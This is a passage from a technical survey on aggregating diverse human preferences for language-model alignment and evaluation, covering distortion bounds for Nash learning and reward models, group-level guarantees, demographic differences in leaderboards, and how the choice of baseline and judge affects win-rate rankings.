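A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half the highest possible average utility. The bounds below assume unlimited comparisons, so none of the loss comes from sampling error.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose k = 4.6, so users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users value a liver dish at 1 and every other dish at 0, while the remaining 81% value the liver at 0 and every other dish at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses the liver, and the second group chooses the other dish 61% of the time, so the liver wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two of the other dishes also split evenly. The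 liver's average utility is 0.19 and each other dish's is 0.08, but the developer sees only even splits and can't tell which dish has the higher average. With many dishes on the menu, any method will probably choose one with less than half the liver's average utility.

As the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the minority shrinks with it, the ratio approaches

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

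which is 2.34 when k is 4.6. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user. The limit rises with k because consistent choices reveal less about how strongly people feel. If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle notice that some users choose the liver again and again. But the same limit applies to any method that seldom picks a response which loses to every other response by majority, and most voting rules that theorists recommend have this property.

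Nash learning from human feedback achieves the limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, so it wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy of highest average utility. The proof compares two slopes. With k = 4.6, the preference curve rises by 1.15 per unit of utility at its centre, while a straight line from the centre to the end of the range rises by only 0.49. The curve never rises faster than the first slope, and when a response is worse, the preference probability falls at least as fast as the second. For utilities u and v, therefore,

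σ(k(u − v)) − ½ ≤ 1.15u − 0.49v.

If u is the Nash policy's response and v is the best policy's, the left side is at least zero when averaged over users. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 0.49/1.15, or about 43%, of the best possible.

This guarantee doesn't prevent the mistake in the first example. Response A beats the baseline in 51.7% of comparisons and B in 51.0%, so Nash learning would choose A too. If each user's least-liked option is worth 0, B has about 1.8 times A's average utility, which is within the guarantee's limit.

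Reward-model training has a weaker guarantee. With k = 4.6, the formulas of Gölz and colleagues give it a distortion between 3.1 and 5.5 when the policy is unconstrained. If the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. It has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

The construction behind the exponential result closely resembles a test against a fixed baseline. Suppose 9% of users value the salad at 1 and both the soup and the roast at 0, while the other 91% value the roast at 1, the soup at 0.22 and the salad at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve the roast, which beats the salad 90% of the time and the soup 93% of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks the salad above the soup. But the soup has more than twice the salad's average utility, and users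 would prefer it in 67% of direct comparisons.

This does no harm if the model can suggest the roast. But if the starting model almost never suggests it, the KL constraint leaves only the soup and the salad, and training favours the salad. A small model compared against stored GPT-4 answers that it can't match is in a similar position. In a version of the example with k = 8, the soup is worth about 37 times as much as the salad.

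The published bounds are for methods that use comparisons among all the responses, so they don't necessarily apply to a win rate against one baseline. Nash learning can't use win rates against a single baseline, because it requires comparisons between the candidates. The upper limit for reward-model training still applies if the baseline is one of the candidates and there is no KL penalty. In that case, the response with the highest win rate wins at least half of its comparisons with the baseline, and applying the inequality to that response and to the one with the highest average utility gives the same limit of 5.5. This guarantees only 18% of the best possible average utility.

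### Guarantees for separate groups

Even a policy with a high average utility can serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to systems that have some information about their users, such as their settings or custom instructions. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any single policy achieves an average utility of ½, but a system that can identify each user's group can achieve 1.

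Training a separate policy for each group would work if nobody belonged to two groups, but a user may be both a vegetarian and a student, and can receive only one response. Training one for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies. The method of Brodkey and colleagues instead keeps one response distribution for each group, combines those that apply to a user, and updates them after the user's single comparison. With enough data, it matches the optimal distortion limit for every group at once. With k = 4.6, each group gets at least 43% of the average utility that the best single policy for that group would provide. A group gets almost all of that utility if nearly all its members have the same favourite response and the KL constraint allows the system to give it.

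A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person to train it and separate ratings to measure utility. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This is a sizeable improvement, but the test included only four options and the choices were simulated.

Developers have to define the groups in advance and know which users belong to them, both during training and when the model is in use. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but getting enough data from a group that makes up 1% of users takes ten times as many users in total as for one that makes up 10%. If group membership doesn't help predict what people like, using groups doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

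### What it costs to recover average utility

Since L is a user's log odds of preferring the response to the baseline, averaging log odds over users would give the average utility difference, even with a fixed baseline. But one answer from a user doesn't reveal that user's log odds. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) is about how many times each user has to compare the same two models on the same task.

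Consider response A again, and another response that everyone values 0.07 units above the baseline. Both have a pooled win rate of 51.7%. If each user compares each response with the baseline twice, users choose A both times in 37% of cases, but the other response both times in only 27%. Asking twice therefore shows that users disagree about A.

Two answers per user aren't always enough to determine which response has the higher average utility. If a user prefers a response with probability p, the probability of a particular series of d answers with w wins is p^w(1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial in p of degree d. However many users the developer asks, d answers from each can establish only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. Average utility is the average of log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial. Two populations can therefore give the same pattern of answers even though a different response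 has the higher average utility in each.

A polynomial can approximate the log odds, though, and the error shrinks exponentially as d grows. One way to do this, with q = 1 − p, is to keep the first d terms of the series

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

The developer can estimate the average of p³, for example, from how often users prefer the response three times in a row. For response A, the estimate is positive with up to four answers per user and negative with five. With ten it is −0.13, while the true value is −0.5.

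Aiyer and Shao show that the number of answers needed from each user grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that matters, and that no method can improve on this rate. A more obvious method is to estimate each user's utilities, clip the estimates to the permitted range and average them. Clipping biases the estimates, so this method can need a number of answers proportional to 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.01, log(1/Δ) is 4.6 and 1/Δ² is 10,000, although the actual number of answers also depends on how consistently users choose.

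In a randomised version of their method, most users answer only once or twice, a few answer many times, and the later answers get extra weight. In simulations, the average ranged from 1 to 2.24 answers per user per task. Like the others, this version compares every model with one reference model, so it would suit an evaluation with a fixed baseline.

The number of users still grows in proportion to 1/Δ², and each user's answers have to be independent of one another. Someone who has just chosen the curry over the chicken will probably remember that choice and repeat it, in which case the second answer adds no information. Existing data doesn't supply the repeated answers either. Chatbot Arena's dataset of January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes covered different prompts and models.

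Developers could also record which judgments came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the ranking by average utility in general. With two judgments from each annotator, however, a developer can estimate how much users' preferences vary and correct DPO with the approximation

E[σ(L)] ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V,

where m is the average of L, V is its variance and σ″ measures the curvature of σ. For response A, m is −0.5 and V is 5.25. Ignoring the variance gives a predicted win rate of 37.8%, and the correction raises this to 52.9%, close to the actual 51.7%. But the paper's method of estimating V from pairs of judgments would give only 1.9 here, because strong preferences flatten out on the logistic curve. The correction would then close only about 40% of the gap. This may help explain why the researchers got better results when they made the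 correction stronger than their theory recommends.

An exact method requires much more data. Suppose there are ten equally common types of user, seven of which gain 1 unit from A and three of which lose 4, and one user of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues use only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that a unanimous verdict favours A are the product of the ten users' odds, e^(7 − 12), so unanimous rejections are 148 times as common as unanimous approvals. This correctly shows that A is worse on average, but the ten users agree only about once in 10,000 comparisons, and the developer has to discard the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that finds the best policy has to ignore every comparison on which users disagree.

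They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage. A developer could also keep the models separate and give each user the response that suits them. In the first example, giving A to the users who like it and B to everyone else raises the average to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715, far higher than any single response achieves. UserAlign uses a separate objective for each user and prompt, and needs about ten questions for a dinner suggestion. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where personalisation is undesirable because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

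### Whether average utility is the right target

All these remedies aim at average utility, which makes sense only if different people's utilities share a scale, and choices don't provide one. Suppose Ann prefers the curry to the chicken 88% of the time, and Ben prefers the chicken 73% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, Ann gains 2 units from the curry and Ben loses 1, so the average favours the curry. But Ben may read the suggestions less carefully, which would make his choices understate how much he cares. If he cares three times as much as they imply, the average favours the chicken. Gölz and colleagues, Aiyer and Shao, and Brodkey and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone chooses with the same consistency. Real users' consistency surely varies, so even a perfect estimate of average log odds might not measure average wellbeing.

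The best argument for majority preference is that voting doesn't require a common scale, and nobody gains influence by choosing more consistently or feeling more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues favour average utility in the Pell Grant case but also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But limiting each person's influence doesn't make people answer honestly. A user who likes curry best, then pasta, then the baseline chicken can help the curry by claiming to prefer chicken to pasta.

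Others would protect the users a policy serves worst. Gölz and colleagues describe max-min methods, which group users by preference and maximise the reward of the worst-served group. They call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for aligning a model with a diverse population. Shirali and colleagues object that users' choices don't show who is worst off. Suppose Ann values chicken at 1 and curry at 3, while Ben values chicken at 4 and curry at 3. The max-min choice is curry, because its lowest utility is 3, while chicken's is 1. Subtracting 10 from both of Ben's utilities leaves all his choices unchanged, but the lowest utilities become −7 for curry and −6 for chicken, so the max-min choice becomes chicken. Curry has the higher average either way. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages of users' utilities avoid this problem, and they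 choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification.

That proof covers rules that use each response's utility on its own. A developer could get around it by using each user's gain over the baseline, which stays the same when a constant is added to all of that user's utilities. The developer could then choose the response whose smallest gain across users is largest. In the first example this would be B, since nobody loses. This rule is very cautious. It would reject a response that made a contented user slightly worse off, even if the response greatly helped a user whom the baseline served badly. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice between such rules as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

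## How much preferences differ between people and between tasks

The choice between these rules matters little if users mostly agree. Disagreement between users is hard to measure, though, because the same person sometimes judges the same pair of responses differently when asked again.

### How often people repeat their own choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases, or 74% when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. With so few pairs, the 68% has a standard error of at least 5 percentage points, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports that even qualified evaluators struggle to stay consistent when they compare complex, high-quality responses.

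Two people with the same preferences will still disagree sometimes, because people don't always pick the response they like better. If each person picks it with probability 0.8, they agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is also how often one person would repeat their own choice. Researchers should therefore compare the agreement between users with about 68% in this example, not with 100%.

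If two users' answers each independently match their own preferences 80% of the time, the users will agree on 68% of the pairs where their preferences are the same and 32% of the pairs where they are opposite. If they agree on 60% of all pairs, then their preferences differ on about 22% of pairs, although their answers differ on 40%.

This calculation treats every changed answer as an error. Some participants may have changed their minds in the three days, and some may have called the pair a tie the second time. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell these cases apart.

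### Differences between age groups

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) studied differences between groups on a much larger scale in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They work at Prolific, which recruits research participants, and their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models. After at least three messages, the participant picked an overall winner or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group.

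To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged the differences between each model's rank in one group and its rank overall. The average was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The rank of Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, varied widely with age. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over.

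Some of this movement is noise. If a group makes 2,000 comparisons among 28 models, each model appears in only about 143 of them, so its win rate in that group has a standard error of about 4 points. The researchers reduced the noise by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall result, more strongly when the group has little data or when groups generally differ little.

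Suppose a model wins 50% of comparisons overall and 60% in one group of this size. Partial pooling gives an estimate of about 53% for the group's win rate if true differences between groups are typically about 3 points, and about 58% if they are typically 8 points.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score can move one of them several places. This affects comparisons between ethnic and political groups too, so it probably doesn't explain why the shifts between age groups were about twice as large. Partial pooling may have widened that gap a little, since it shrinks weaker differences more.

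The differences had little effect on the top of the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it ranked first among older participants in both countries. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an article about an earlier release with 27 models, reports that differences between groups weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top-level rankings. A developer choosing one model for everyone could have relied on the pooled result.

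A developer who tests models mainly on young people could misjudge how well they would do in a population with more older people, and some platforms have few older users. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the median age on the company's comparison platform was 31, and only 7.4% of users were 55 or older. If a model won 60% of comparisons with users under 55 and 40% with those 55 or older, its overall win rate would be 58.5% on that platform, but 53% in a population where a third of people were 55 or older.

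The age differences may not reflect different tastes, because participants chose their own topics. Suppose people of all ages prefer a model's response to the baseline 60% of the time on cooking and 40% on health. If 80% of younger people's questions are about cooking and 80% of older people's are about health, the model wins 56% of younger people's comparisons and 44% of older people's. Older users still get worse results, but the developer should improve the answers about health rather than build a different model for older people.

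Rank shifts also don't show how much anyone loses, because a fall from first to tenth could reflect a small or large loss.

### Rankings for individual Chatbot Arena users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used a public Chatbot Arena dataset to rank models for individual users. They selected the 115 of its 13,383 users who had voted at least 25 times, and ranked up to 20 models for each user from that user's votes alone. They then calculated the rank correlation between each user's ranking and the global ranking, which is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

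They scored the models using both the Bradley-Terry model and the Elo system from chess. Elo starts every model at the same score and transfers points from the loser to the winner after each vote.

| | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation with the global ranking | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 42.6% | 9.6% |

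Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is misleading for most users. They suggest that the Bradley-Terry scores capture individual preferences that Elo averages away. But both methods used the same votes, and each user's scores came only from that user's votes, so Elo couldn't have created agreement by mixing in other users' votes. If users had nothing in common, the Elo correlation would also have been close to zero.

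A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry method works poorly with so few votes. If a model wins all its comparisons that one user judges, its best-fitting score is infinite, and the order of several such models is arbitrary.

Even a correlation of 0.43 is about what one would expect from users with no individual tastes at all. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 14 points, and a user shares the general opinion exactly. These users submitted an average of 59 different prompts. With 59 votes, each of 20 models appears about six times, and its measured win rate has a standard error of about 21 points. The correlation between the measured and true win rates would then be about

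14 / √(14² + 21²) ≈ 0.55.

With 25 votes, the minimum in the study, it would be about 0.40. The users may well have had different tastes, but low correlations from so few votes don't show that they did.

The study's better evidence comes from a network trained to predict a user's model scores from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. On 18 users left out of the training, its error for Elo scores was 35% lower than the error from predicting the same average scores for every user. Pure noise can't be predicted, so this suggests that some differences between users are real. The improvement is probably overstated, however, because the researchers chose the network's design by its error on the same 18 users. The result also doesn't show that users would disagree about the same prompt, because topics were among the predictors.

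A more direct test would be to split each user's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than other users' votes do. Few people vote often enough for this. On Scale AI's platform, about 60% of users took part in three or fewer comparisons.

### The same choices in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) removed the differences in prompts by having people choose among the same responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses to express different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

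Most of the prompts contrasted either traditional values with secular ones or an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression. In a prompt of the first kind, someone might be grieving a loss, and one response might offer religious comfort while another offers secular advice. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for the balanced response, and averaged each person's scores. The averages clustered around the middle in every country, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. A single figure for each country would hide much of this disagreement.

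Chance accounts for part of this spread too. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. If participants picked at random among the three selected responses, their average scores would have a standard deviation of 0.15, and about 95% of those scores would fall between 0.2 and 0.8.

The study also found that the responses researchers normally compare vary less than people's preferences. In English, 21 language models almost always gave secular responses that favoured self-expression, and these matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, four random samples from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

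This limits what a win rate can show about disagreement. If the baseline and all the candidates express the same values, users may seem to agree because they never see the responses that would divide them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the more varied kind of sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. For more than 2,500 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can measure disagreement that isn't caused by people asking different things.

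### How one person's preferences change with the task

*EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of people who seem to want different styles for different prompts. One person preferred numbered steps in a response about cooking lasagne but continuous prose in one about last-minute exam revision. Another preferred a neutral account of a dispute over wedding invitations but a fuller narrative about an insurance claim.

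Each example consists of only two choices. Someone who always wants the same style but picks it only 80% of the time would choose different styles for two prompts 32% of the time. The responses may also have differed in ways other than style.

The paper's method, EXACT, provides stronger evidence. For each of a user's past choices, it finds the three attributes, from a list of 42 such as "formal" and "concise", that best explain the choice. When the user submits a new prompt, it finds the most similar past prompt and reuses those attributes. This predicted users' choices better than applying one set of attributes to all of a user's prompts, and the result held for three language models.

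The tests were small, however. On PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between model responses, each run used ten users with about 20 choices each and kept a fifth of the choices, about 40, for testing. With so few test choices, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 7 points. The paper reports variation of less than one point between runs, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

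Yu and colleagues also prove that pooling a user's choices across topics can leave an error that more data won't remove. Suppose a user's taste for concise answers is +1 on technical questions and −1 on personal ones, and the user asks both equally often. The pooled estimate approaches 0, which is wrong by 1 for both kinds of question.

With limited data, though, pooling can still be better. Suppose each choice gives an estimate of the user's taste with a variance of 4, and the user has made 20 choices:

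| User's taste on the two kinds of question | Average squared error, pooled | Average squared error, separate |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Separate estimates avoid the error from pooling, but each uses only ten choices. They are better only if the user's tastes differ enough between tasks to outweigh the extra noise from the smaller samples.

Differences between models also depend on the task. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were much more common. A pooled win rate would therefore understate the benefit to people who mostly ask hard questions.

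### Reporting win rates by group and task

Developers can replace a single pooled figure with a table of win rates by group and task. They have to record the group and task for each comparison and collect enough comparisons for every cell. Estimating a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 400 comparisons. With 22 groups and five kinds of task, that comes to about 44,000 comparisons for each model.

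The main objection is that small subgroups make the estimates unreliable. Even if groups and tasks made no difference, five or six of the 110 cells would probably differ from the overall win rate by more than two standard errors. The most extreme results are the least trustworthy, because with a standard error of 4 points in each of 22 independent groups, chance alone would put the best and worst win rates about 15 points apart on average.

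Partial pooling reduces such errors, but it gives a small group with unusual preferences an estimate close to the majority's, and such groups are the main reason to report separate figures. Developers could publish the raw win rate and the number of comparisons beside the pooled estimate, so that readers can see how much pooling changed the result. Developers should also collect more data from important groups whose estimates are uncertain.

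Prolific's leaderboard gives each model a consistency score, based on the variance of the model's score across the 22 groups and scaled so that the most consistent model gets 100. It also names the groups in which each model does best and worst. A model that every group dislikes equally would look very consistent, so the consistency score is useful only alongside the overall result.

### The share of users who are worse off

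Developers could also report the share of users for whom a response, or a model, is worse than the baseline, which is different from the share of comparisons it loses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses that used stored information about the user with responses from the same model without it. The 87 participants judged responses to their own past questions. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the response with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the baseline in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. About 42% of participants may have preferred the baseline every time, or all of them may have preferred it about 42% of the time.

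Telling these cases apart requires several answers from each user. Even then, counting the users who choose the baseline more often than not would be misleading, because some will do so by chance. Suppose every user prefers the new model's responses with probability 0.75, so nobody is worse off. If each user makes three comparisons, about 16% will still choose the baseline at least twice. With nine comparisons each, about 5% will choose it at least five times.

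The full pattern of answers is more informative. In this example, only 1.6% of users would choose the baseline all three times. If 16% of users always preferred the baseline, all of that 16% would choose it all three times. A developer can therefore fit a distribution of preference probabilities to the pattern and estimate how much of the distribution lies below one half, though three answers per person would give only a rough estimate.

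### Leaderboards that represent large groups

Reporting by group requires developers to know which groups matter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that protects any sufficiently large group of users who share a preference, even if nobody has identified the group.

One example compares two populations of users choosing among six models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second has more varied tastes. Each pair of models splits the vote as it does in the first population, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard is the same for both populations, with a, b and c at the top. If users try only the top three, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, while 40% of the first population see only the three models they like least.

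The proposed safeguard is local stability. A set of k top models is locally stable if, for every model outside the set, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k in the set. For the top three, the limit is one third. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so that set is not stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable. For the top two, the limit is one half, so the rule would allow a top two without f, even though the same 40% of users prefer f to both models. A full ranking has to meet the condition for every k.

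The algorithm selects models in rounds:

1. Fill about half of the k places with models that suit a large share of users.
2. Ask sampled users to compare these models with alternative sets, and set aside the users whom the chosen models already suit well.
3. Fill about half of the remaining places with models chosen for everyone else, and repeat.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the resulting set is within a factor of about 16 of local stability. For the top ten, this gives a limit of 160% of users, which has no effect because it exceeds 100%. For a full ranking, the factor is about 64.

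The algorithm did much better in simulations. The researchers built an artificial population from Chatbot Arena data, with 20 models and a typical ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. When users in each category had very similar preferences, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five models. Both versions of the new method were stable at every cut-off. Because the simulated groups were based on prompt categories, the result shows that a leaderboard can neglect common tasks, but not how often real leaderboards neglect groups of people.

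The system also has to choose each user's comparisons based on their earlier answers, and the number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. That is a problem on a platform where most people make three or fewer. The theory assumes that a user always gives the same answer about the same two models, but people in the repeat study did so only 68% of the time. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may depend on the prompt and on randomness in the responses, and they leave both to future work.

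Win rates against a fixed baseline aren't enough to check local stability, because that requires knowing which model each user prefers among those that beat the baseline.

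## How the choice of baseline changes the result

When users want different things, changing the baseline can reverse which of two responses has the higher win rate, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose all of a system's users value a mild curry at 1.5, but half love spicy food and value a spicy curry at 4, while the other half value it at 0. Everyone chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The developer could use toast as the baseline, which everyone values at 0, or a chilli soup, which the spice lovers value at 3 and the rest at 0.

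| Baseline | Win rate of the spicy curry | Win rate of the mild curry |
|---|---|---|
| Toast | 74.1% | 81.8% |
| Chilli soup | 61.6% | 50.0% |

A single Bradley-Terry user could not produce this reversal, because that user's win rates follow the order of the utilities whatever the baseline. Within each group, the order of the two curries also stays the same, but the size of the lead changes with the baseline. Against toast, spice lovers choose either curry most of the time (98% and 82%), so the spicy curry leads by only 16 percentage points among them. The mild curry's 32-point lead among everyone else outweighs this. Against the chilli soup, spice lovers choose the spicy curry 73% of the time and the mild one only 18%, and this 55-point lead is large enough for the spicy curry to win overall.

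The baseline therefore affects how much weight each group's preference has. The spicy curry has the higher average utility, 2 against 1.5, so the chilli soup baseline ranks the dishes in the same order as average utility. A developer who sees only the pooled win rates can't tell which baseline matches average utility.

Even with a single judge, a leaderboard that averages over prompts can rank models differently depending on the baseline. If one model is excellent at coding and ordinary at writing, while another is fairly good at both, which one ranks higher may depend on whether the baseline is good at coding.

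### Cycles in judges' preferences

Cyclic preferences can also make a ranking depend on the baseline. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in how two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, ranked three models' responses to the same AlpacaEval instruction. Each judge compared every pair of responses twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

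With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles occurred on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they occurred on 21% to 23% of instructions in every case. This is little better than chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time (two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles). Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences on over 96% of instructions.

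GPT-4 Turbo produced some cycles even when the order of the responses made no difference, so sensitivity to position isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but increased the number of cycles. Both judges are now old, and the stronger one produced far fewer cycles, so current judges may produce fewer still.

The researchers then ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. They found no cycles between models after averaging over all the instructions. Even so, only four of the 20 models had the same rank every time, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of the ranks on average.

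Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to non-transitive preferences. Their evidence includes both cycles and milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model implies that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Averaging over different kinds of prompt can produce such a gap without any cycles, as in the curry example. Chance contributes too, since a win rate from 805 instructions can have a standard error of almost 2 points, enough to swap the ranks of two similar models. The rankings depend on the baseline, but cycles may not be the main reason.

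### An experiment with 22 baselines

To test how well different baselines work, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judge models compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they ranked the models using all the pairs, then ranked them again 22 times, each time with a different model as the baseline and only the comparisons against it. They measured agreement between rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

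With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, with 0.818. This means the ranking based on Gemma put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, and the one based on o3 put 21 in the wrong order.

The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst baseline for all five judges. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons on those prompts couldn't show which of the other models was better. A very weak baseline has the opposite problem, because every model beats it.

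The evidence against weak baselines is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was the second-worst baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge but better than average with two of the other judges. When the researchers repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models, Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was clearly the worst baseline. Using it as the baseline put 11 of 55 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with one for the best baselines.

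The paper is inconsistent about how much a bad baseline can reduce agreement. Its introduction gives a maximum drop of 0.19 in τ relative to the all-pairs ranking, but its detailed results for one judge, GPT-OSS 120B, range from 0.948 to 0.662, a drop of 0.286. The paper also compares the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which come from human votes. In that comparison, the text gives a drop of 0.19 between the best and worst baselines for DeepSeek-V3, but the values in the table range from 0.581 to 0.324, a drop of 0.257. The discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, since the effect is larger in the detailed results than in the text.

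A baseline that reproduces the all-pairs ranking matches only the same judge's ranking, which can differ from the human one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking had a τ of 0.495 with the human ranking, so the two put about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. Single baselines averaged 0.480. The all-pairs ranking therefore matched the human ranking hardly better than a ranking from a randomly picked baseline would, though much better than the ranking with o3 as the baseline.

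### How many comparisons a ranking needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. If the judge records only wins and losses, one model must beat the baseline and the other must lose to it, which happens most often when half of the models beat the baseline. Even then, not much more than half of cases can be informative on average. A five-level scale can make more cases informative because it also separates a clear win from a slight one. On that scale, 45% of cases were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share among the baselines tested.

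Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts. A developer needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. At o3 Mini's rate of informative prompts, that takes 1,012 prompts in total, and at o3's rate it takes 1,372, but Arena-Hard 2.0 has only 750. If each prompt counts only as a win or a loss and half the prompts are informative, the same difference is a 5-point gap in win rate, and detecting it takes about 1,230 prompts. A test that also uses the size of each win requires fewer prompts, but still more than 750.

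Human judgments have similar limits. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that detecting a preference with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is the distance between the win rate and one half. Showing that a response with a true win rate of 55% is better than the baseline therefore takes about 1,050 judgments. Showing that one model's win rate against the baseline is 5 points higher than another's takes about 2,100 independent judgments of each, because both win rates are uncertain.

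Published win-rate improvements are often too small for the benchmarks used to detect them. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 53 improvements from research papers and found a median gain of 7.0 points. To estimate the smallest detectable gain, Anand had four judge models compare 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. With one judge, the estimate was 10.1 points for a benchmark of 500 prompts and 9.8 for one of 805. Of the 53 improvements, 37 (70%) were smaller than the detectable gain. With two judges, 27 (51%) were still too small to detect.

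These thresholds are high mainly because judges differ in which systems they favour, and adding prompts can't reduce that difference. Anand's variance estimates imply that the threshold with one judge would still be 9.2 points with unlimited prompts. If the question is only whether one particular judge prefers the new system, 500 prompts are enough to detect a gain of about 4 points, which is smaller than the median published gain. Many of the 53 improvements may therefore be real for the judge that the researchers used, but they might disappear with a different judge. The 70% is a rough estimate, because it comes from a small experiment and most of the papers used other prompts, judges and baselines.

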